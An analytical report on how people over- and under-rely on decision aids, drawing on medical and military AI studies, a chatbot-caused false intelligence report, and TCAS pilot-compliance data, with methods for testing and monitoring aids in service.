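The reply to this worry is that an aid that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for people to catch. The table compares hypothetical aids over 1,000 cases.

| Aid | Errors | Share people catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Learned model | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Learned model, nobody checks | 20 | 0% | 20 |

People are much worse at catching the learned model's errors, yet fewer than half as many get through. Even if they catch none, the new aid is better when

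*new error rate < old error rate × (1 − share of old errors caught)*

In the example, 2% is less than 10% × 0.4, or 4%. The comparison leaves out correct advice that people reject and assumes all errors are equally harmful. If the learned model's uncaught errors were on average more than 2.2 times (40 ÷ 18) as harmful as the simple rule's, the simple rule would do less harm.

This mixture of benefit and harm occurred in a slower medical task. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. When a language model helped them, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. Hospitals could reasonably accept this if the new errors were no more serious than the old ones.

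An aid's low error rate is a weaker reason to use it if that rate can rise without anyone noticing. Suppose a faulty sensor or a bad update makes the learned model wrong in half of all cases. If people still catch only 10% of its errors, 450 of every 1,000 cases go wrong. The people who should notice the rise have had little practice at spotting errors.

### Heart sounds from a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this situation in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers set the AI's recommendations by hand but told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first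 ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants had no time limit and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

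The early decline would have been hard to notice. If a person is right with probability *a*, the AI with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they disagree in this share of cases:

*disagreement = a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)*

The table assumes a participant who would be right 80% of the time alone.

| AI's reliability | Expected disagreements in 10 recordings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
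| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 8 |

The fall from 90% to 60% adds fewer than two disagreements in ten, which could easily be chance. The last block is harder to explain this way, because a participant like this would disagree with eight of the ten recommendations, and the researchers had also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording. Most participants still did not report a change.

Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in these first answers declined across the blocks, and sooner than trust in the AI did, although the answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement rather than the AI's. The published procedure included no feedback on answers, so participants had little besides that figure to judge by.

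The half of the participants who had to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who saw it first, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65%. But in the alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under a timer overrelied less when they answered first. The puzzles had rules that people could use to prove an answer right, while someone who thinks they hear a faint murmur has no such proof. That may explain the different results, but nobody has tested it.

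A real malfunction might be slower or more erratic, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have other clues. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, but fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the accuracy of unaided answers stayed steady. Participants had unlimited time, so hurry does not explain the results. Someone with five seconds to respond would probably find a failing aid even harder to detect.

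### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

People can also waste a good model by not acting on it. An emergency dispatcher who recognises from a phone call that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to give chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model in Copenhagen that analysed calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once. They had no fixed deadline, and the calls lasted almost seven minutes on average.

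Over 169,049 calls, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But showing dispatchers the model's alerts made no significant difference to their performance. Among 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 65% of cases with the alert and 62% without it.

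Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so a worthwhile improvement remains possible. Dispatchers could also have saved time, since the alert appeared an average of 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

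Dispatchers had a reason to hesitate, because only 17.8% of the model's alerts were true. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest. The model was therefore right only about 3% of the time when it suspected an arrest and the dispatcher did not. By the rule for setting thresholds, dispatchers should defer to the model in these cases if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Many people would accept 28 unnecessary responses to save a life, but the emergency service should decide this in advance rather than leave it to each dispatcher during a call.

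The model was also not running for about a quarter of the service's calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether it was running, so they had no good reason to rely on the absence of an alert.

### Identifying enemies and aircraft

In the Copenhagen trial, experienced staff had their own evidence from the caller. People defer more when their own evidence is weak. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had people play drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants decided which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, all with no time limit. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were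 random.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Initial accuracy was 72% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but final accuracy after a disagreement was only 54% and 41%, respectively.

These results show strong deference, but the participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. They got no feedback on their accuracy, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 trials. A person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree at least that often in about one in six such sessions. A participant who noticed the disagreements could therefore still reasonably have believed that the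 robot was good.

In an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to make a first judgement of whether a partly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants usually then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

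Some of the advice was right, and the participants had good reason to accept help, since in untimed practice they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing. They switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on how much of the aircraft was visible as well as on the time limit, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

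Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the survey group in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

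Both percentages include trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong, so the bad advice could not have caused the error. Cadets had been right in 77% of practice trials and the comparison group, drawn from the public, in 52%. If those scores reflect how often their first answers were right, cadets followed the advice in roughly 11% of the trials in which wrong advice contradicted them, and the comparison group in about 35%.

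The paper suggests that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' resistance. Its evidence for this is limited, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person was in. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an aid with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

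People describe themselves as more sceptical than Holbrook's participants proved to be. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant advised by a robot reported following it blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a record of whether participants changed their answers.

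### AI-assisted targeting

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

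Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations but consider the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. How long the reviews lasted and what the reviewers checked therefore remain in dispute. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target could settle this, but the army has not published them.

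The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers had only 20 seconds, the army could give them more time. If commanders had knowingly accepted a high risk of misidentification, longer reviews under the same rules might change little. In either case, a reviewer who checks only whether a target is male cannot tell when the system has picked the wrong man.

The United States has also used AI to speed up targeting, though the published figures are in minutes rather than seconds. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, let 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

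The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. This does not establish that the AI caused the mistake, since people could have missed the note without it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. If he is right, the military has adopted faster software at a time when it has few specialists to check the recommendations.

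### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, there was just enough time to catch an error in an intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

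Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". The account depends on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. Nobody has publicly established what the ship was carrying.

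The officials could still examine the evidence and recall the aircraft, which a crew with an interceptor already in flight may be unable to do. But having time was not enough to correct the mistake. The report had circulated through the military without a thorough check, perhaps because its familiar format made it look like an analyst's work. If a label had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, readers would have known which claim to check first. When a decision must be made in seconds, someone has to check such claims before they reach the person who must act.

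### Loss of skill

People who use a good aid every day may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious spots on the live video as a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors whose clinics introduced such software. In procedures without AI, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

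Critics have offered other explanations. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of the searching. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should probably have affected those too. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of software did not improve detection.

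A stronger test would compare two groups working without the aid, as *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes. In simplified form, its measure is

*skill effect = unaided performance after a period with the aid − unaided performance after the same period without it*

A negative result means the aid has eroded people's skill, and a positive one means it has taught them something. The colonoscopy study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so other changes over the same period could have caused the fall.

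*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and then without it. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. But people chose whether to ask, so the difference may be because weaker solvers asked more. Later skill was more closely associated with how much people kept reasoning for themselves than with how often they asked for help.

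This is another reason to have people form their own view first when there is time. Doing so did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest it may help preserve diagnostic skill. Pilots and drivers have no time for this in an emergency, so they would have to practise without the aid in training.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people are often more capable with AI but may become less capable when they lose it. How much this matters on average depends on how often they have to work without it. The aid comes out ahead if

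*gain while it works > loss while it is down × (share of time down / share of time working)*

If people's unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, as in the colonoscopy study, and the aid was down for a quarter of the time, as in Copenhagen, the aid would have to add more than 2 points while it worked to improve detection overall. With 1% downtime, it would need to add only about 0.06. The calculation assumes that breakdowns are no more common in difficult cases than in easy ones. A camera-based alert that fails in heavy rain violates this assumption, because it leaves the driver to brake unaided on a wet road, where a loss of skill would do the most harm.

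## Testing the aid with people and checking it in service

A test of the aid alone cannot show whether people will respond too slowly, accept wrong advice or lose their skills. The buyer has to test it with the people who will use it, and then check that they behave the same way in service. Researchers can do this check on a large scale with radar recordings of TCAS encounters, but the results depend heavily on how they score a pilot's response.

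### Three comparisons under a real deadline

Evaluators need to measure how well people do alone, how well the aid does alone, and how well people do with the aid, all on the same cases. People with an aid can do worse than either they or the aid would alone. One group should work with the aid and another without it, because people who do both carry habits from one condition to the next.

Each case should end when the real one would, because if people can overrun the countdown, the test only measures how they act when they feel hurried. Participants should also have their usual other tasks and long stretches without an alert. TCAS issued about one resolution advisory per 7,000 flight hours in the European recordings, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might get one every ten years. No simulator session can reproduce a gap that long. The closest substitute is the first alert given to someone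 who does not know what the test is about, so evaluators should report the response to it separately from responses to later alerts.

The test should include every combination of danger and advice that people will meet.

| Situation | Aid | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Correct alert or advisory | Compliance and response time |
| Danger | Wrong advisory | Overreliance |
| Danger | Silence | Whether people notice the danger themselves |
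| No danger | False alarm | Needless action, and slower responses to later alerts |
| No danger | Silence | Needless action, and performance on other work |

For each case, evaluators should record the choice, the time of the first movement and the time when the response was complete. A correct response after the deadline is a failure, and so is no response. Evaluators must count missing responses separately, because the average response time improves when the slowest people give up and are left out of it. Evaluators should set the scoring rules before the first trial.

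### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5%. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

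| Aim | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| Show that failures are below 1%, if none occur | 300 |
| Show that failures are below 0.1%, if none occur | 3,000 |
| Estimate a percentage to within 10 points | About 100 |
| Detect a fall in failures from 10% to 5% | About 430 with the aid and 430 without |
| Detect a fall in failures from 1% to 0.5% | About 4,700 with the aid and 4,700 without |

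The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Thirty trials each from 10 people are not 300 independent trials, because someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again. A common correction is

*effective trials = trials / [1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation]*

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are to each other. Even a low correlation of 0.1 makes the 300 trials as informative as about 77 independent ones, so a test without failures supports an upper limit of only about 4% on the failure rate. More trials with the same people do little to lower that limit. If one person in ten never responds to a certain alert, a group of 10 people has a 35% chance of including no such person, compared with 4% for a group of 30.

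### Planting errors

An aid that errs once in 1,000 cases will make about one error in a 1,000-case trial, and has a 37% chance of making none. Evaluators would need about 100 errors, and therefore about 100,000 cases, to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of its errors people catch.

Testers can get 100 errors from 1,000 cases by planting one in every ten. But participants are then working with an aid that is wrong 100 times as often as the real one, and they learn to check it. In Manzey's life-support experiment, one early failure cut the share of students who followed a later wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. A test with many planted errors could therefore make overreliance look much rarer than it will be in service. It could also make the aid look slower to use, because people who expect errors take longer to accept correct advice.

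The cleanest test gives each participant a long run of correct advice and then one error, but it takes about 100 people to produce 100 errors. A test with fewer people could give different groups advice that is wrong 10%, 3% or 1% of the time. If people catch a much smaller share of the errors at 1% than at 10%, the result from the 10% group overstates how well people will catch errors in service.

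Evaluators can then combine the results at the real error rate:

*failures in service = share of advice that is right × failure rate when it is right + share that is wrong × failure rate when it is wrong*

Suppose the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and people fail 2% of the time when it is right, mostly by responding late. The total failure rate is 2.0% if they also fail in 5% of the cases where the aid is wrong, and 2.1% if they fail in 90% of them. For a very accurate aid, most failures may come from good advice that people follow too late or not at all. Overreliance matters more if wrong advice does much greater harm, or if the aid's error rate could suddenly rise.

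### Nine million flight hours of TCAS

Engineers evaluate collision avoidance systems mainly by simulation, and they need evidence from real flights for their model of the pilot. Simulator evidence alone could mislead them. Pritchett and Fleming's pilots complied fully in 68% of simulator runs, but crews in European airspace seem to have done so less often.

Michalski and Drozdowski used radar recordings of more than nine million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. The recordings included over a million occasions when two aircraft were near each other, and TCAS gave at least one resolution advisory in 1,084 of them. The researchers examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because a shorter one gives the crew little chance to respond. They could not score 144 advisories that only prohibited certain climb or descent rates, because the radar messages did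 not include the limits. Of the rest, three told crews to maintain their current climb or descent, and 1,029 told them to climb, descend or level off.

About three-quarters of those 1,029 were instructions to level off. TCAS typically gives this instruction when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet beyond.

The researchers scored responses in two ways. With the fixed-limit method, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate, within a margin. With the achievable-rate method, they checked whether it had changed its rate as much as it could have by then, assuming the standard 5-second pilot reaction followed by a steady acceleration of 0.25 g. The table gives the share of crews who followed the advisory. The 12-second figures leave out advisories that had already ended.

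| Advisory | Number at 8 s | Fixed limit, 8 s | Fixed limit, 12 s | Achievable rate, 8 s | Achievable rate, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Stop descending and level off | 353 | 42% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Stop climbing and level off | 406 | 44% | 58% | 61% | 57% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |

### Why the headline figure was 38%

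An early article on the results, by Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) in *What's Going On Up There?*, used only the fixed-limit method. It reported that crews followed 38% of advisories and responded to about 40% of level-off advisories by increasing their climb or descent rate instead of reducing it.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. The pilot takes the full 5 seconds to react and then reduces the climb rate by 483 feet per minute every second, as the standard assumes. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The fixed-limit method counts any climb above 500 feet per minute as an "opposite" response to this advisory, so the pilot gets the worst possible score for a textbook response. The achievable-rate method counts the same response as following the advisory.

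The fixed-limit method labelled 315 of the 759 responses to level-off advisories as opposite. The achievable-rate method labelled only one as opposite, because it requires the aircraft's rate to have changed in the wrong direction. Four seconds later, the two methods give nearly the same count of crews following the advisory, because by then a pilot who started on time has usually reached the required rate.

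The achievable-rate method may be slightly lenient. It allows a margin of 300 feet per minute, and each advisory began up to three seconds before the radar received it, so crews had up to three seconds more than the nominal 8. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the fixed-limit method counts too many opposite responses, but they say it may take data recorded on board to settle which method is better.

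Crews responded poorly to climb and descend advisories regardless of the method, with at most about a third following them at either time. The share of climb advisories that ended between 8 and 12 seconds was about the same for crews who were following (36%), responding weakly (39%) and not responding (37%), so the low figures at 12 seconds are not simply due to successful encounters having ended.

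Crews were more likely to follow an advisory that matched what they were already doing. By the achievable-rate method, 40% of crews already climbing followed a climb advisory, compared with 25% of those descending. Airline crews followed 59% of all scored advisories and business-jet crews 40%. Compliance in these recordings was poor at high altitude as well as low. Pilots might ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft, but that should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly.

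### What following did for separation

To see whether compliance mattered, Michalski and Drozdowski selected encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The table shows the average vertical separation at the closest point, using the achievable-rate method, with the number of encounters in brackets.

| Response | Climb advisory | Descend advisory |
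|---|---|---|
| Following | 625 ft (2) | 393 ft (5) |
| Weak | – | 336 ft (3) |
| None | 297 ft (17) | 250 ft (9) |
| Opposite | 129 ft (1) | 69 ft (1) |

The pattern is what we would expect if following the advisories works, but the numbers are tiny and nobody knows how far apart the aircraft would have been without TCAS. Level-off advisories showed no consistent pattern, partly because the aircraft can be closest to each other long after the advisory.

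Crews did not respond in 26 of these 38 close encounters, compared with 63 of all 270 climb and descend advisories. The lack of response may have brought the aircraft close, or crews may respond less when the other aircraft is already near, perhaps because they can see it.

### When not following is safe

A crew that ignores an advisory is not necessarily in danger. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of TCAS advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where pilots often have the other aircraft in sight.

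In 92% of the parallel approaches where crews did not respond to a TCAS advisory, the advisory was to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing. Their reluctance is understandable, but a crew can be wrong about which aircraft triggered the advisory.

An overall compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of danger. Suppose crews ignore 44 of 100 advisories, and 50 of the 100 come when the aircraft are safely separated. The crews could have ignored anywhere from none to 44 of the 50 that mattered. Safety assessors have to find out which crews are not responding, and in what circumstances.

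### A model of who responds

Londner and Moss examined 80,955 US recordings of encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this lenient test, 56% responded, or 62% excluding parallel approaches. The European figures are much lower mainly because the test was stricter. At 8 seconds, 74% of the European crews told to climb had made at least a weak response.

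A Bayesian network represents each feature of an encounter as a node and uses arrows to show which features depend on others. Software searched for the arrows that best fitted the recordings. In the chosen network, five features directly determined the chance of a response:

- whether the advisory opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
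- whether the advisory was to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's climb or descent rate

Once these five factors are known, the others, such as aircraft type, do not improve the model's predictions. The result is a table with a response probability for each combination. The probability was only 4% for crews who received a TCAS instruction to climb while descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute towards parallel runways, with another aircraft less than a nautical mile away. It was almost 100% for an instruction to descend in the same situation, but that figure means little, because an aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute passes the 400-foot test without any pilot action.

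The researchers then simulated almost four million encounters, many of them dangerous, and weighted each by how likely it is in US airspace. In one set of simulations, the chance of a response came from the table and averaged 66%, while in another it was 66% in every encounter. The remaining risk of a near mid-air collision was 21% higher with the table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

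The average was the same, so the difference came from where the responses fell. If "benefit" is the drop in collision risk when a crew responds, then

*average risk removed = average response rate × average benefit + covariance of response and benefit*

The covariance is negative when crews respond less often in the encounters where responding matters most. An estimate that assumes the same response rate in every encounter omits this covariance, and then overstates how much risk the aid removes.

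Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without TCAS. In half of them, following the advisory prevents the near-collision 80% of the time, but crews follow only 50% of advisories. In the other half, following the advisory works 20% of the time, and crews follow 82% of advisories. Multiplying the average response rate (66%) by the average effectiveness (50%) gives an estimate of 330 near-collisions prevented and 670 remaining. Calculating each half separately gives the correct result of 282 prevented and 718 remaining.

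The 21% figure is less certain than the principle. The simulated encounters with the greatest benefit were typically head-on, but many of the real encounters used to estimate their response probabilities were routine procedures in which pilots could probably see the other aircraft. Pilots might respond more often to a real head-on threat. Some of the dangerous combinations also had few or no recordings, and where there were none, the model assumed a 50% chance of a response. For other aids, evaluators should measure responses separately in the most dangerous cases instead of applying an average from routine ones.

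### What to monitor in service

The first check is whether the aid is switched on. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Crews may not notice, because the display still shows nearby traffic. According to SKYbrary's summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an average of 122 flights a day had TCAS out of service. Fourteen aircraft reported it out of service on every day of the fortnight, although the usual European limit is 10 days.

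Resolution advisories are rare enough for an airline to review every one. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), joint guidance from IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (the European air traffic organisation), recommends using flight recorders to compare each response with the required time and rate. A safety manager can then go through an animation of the flight with both pilots and treat the session as a chance to learn, because pilots who expect punishment have a reason not to report what happened.

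The guidance also warns that some pilots start the wrong way and correct themselves within seconds. A check at 8 seconds may miss this, so analysts need to look at the whole response.

Records that begin with an alert leave out the dangerous events that the aid missed. To find these, an organisation has to search independent data, such as radar tracks that show aircraft coming too close without an alert. It should also count alerts per hour of use. A rise in level-off advisories, for example, may mean that pilots are approaching their assigned altitudes too fast. The remedy would then be to change the flying procedure rather than TCAS.

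Monitoring has led to one change in the wording of TCAS instructions. An earlier version used "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to instruct crews to reduce their rate of climb or descent. IATA and EUROCONTROL report that some pilots increased it instead. The current version uses "Level off, level off".

### When to change or withdraw the aid

Before installing the aid, an organisation should decide what result will trigger action and who has the authority to switch the aid off. Small counts vary by chance, so the threshold should be high enough that chance alone would rarely reach it. An organisation that expects five late responses a quarter will see ten or more in about 3% of quarters, or roughly once in eight years, even if nothing has changed, so ten would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A single event can be enough if it exposes a fault that could recur, such as a sensor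 failure that nobody noticed.

The table suggests responses to common findings.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| People do worse with the aid than without it | Withdraw it |
| The aid is silent in a type of danger it should detect | Restrict it to conditions where it works and tell users at once; withdraw it if they cannot avoid relying on it |
| Several people misread the same message | Change the wording or display, and test it again |
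| People respond late to correct alerts | Check the false-alarm rate, lead time and training |
| False alarms cluster in one procedure or place | Change the procedure or the alert rule there |
| An update changes responses in familiar situations | Restore the old version until users have trained on the new one |

Low compliance alone is not a reason to withdraw an aid. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about five, and removing it would take that benefit away from crews who do respond. An aid should be judged against how the same people perform without it, so the first test should include a condition without the aid. That comparison may no longer be possible once everyone has the aid.
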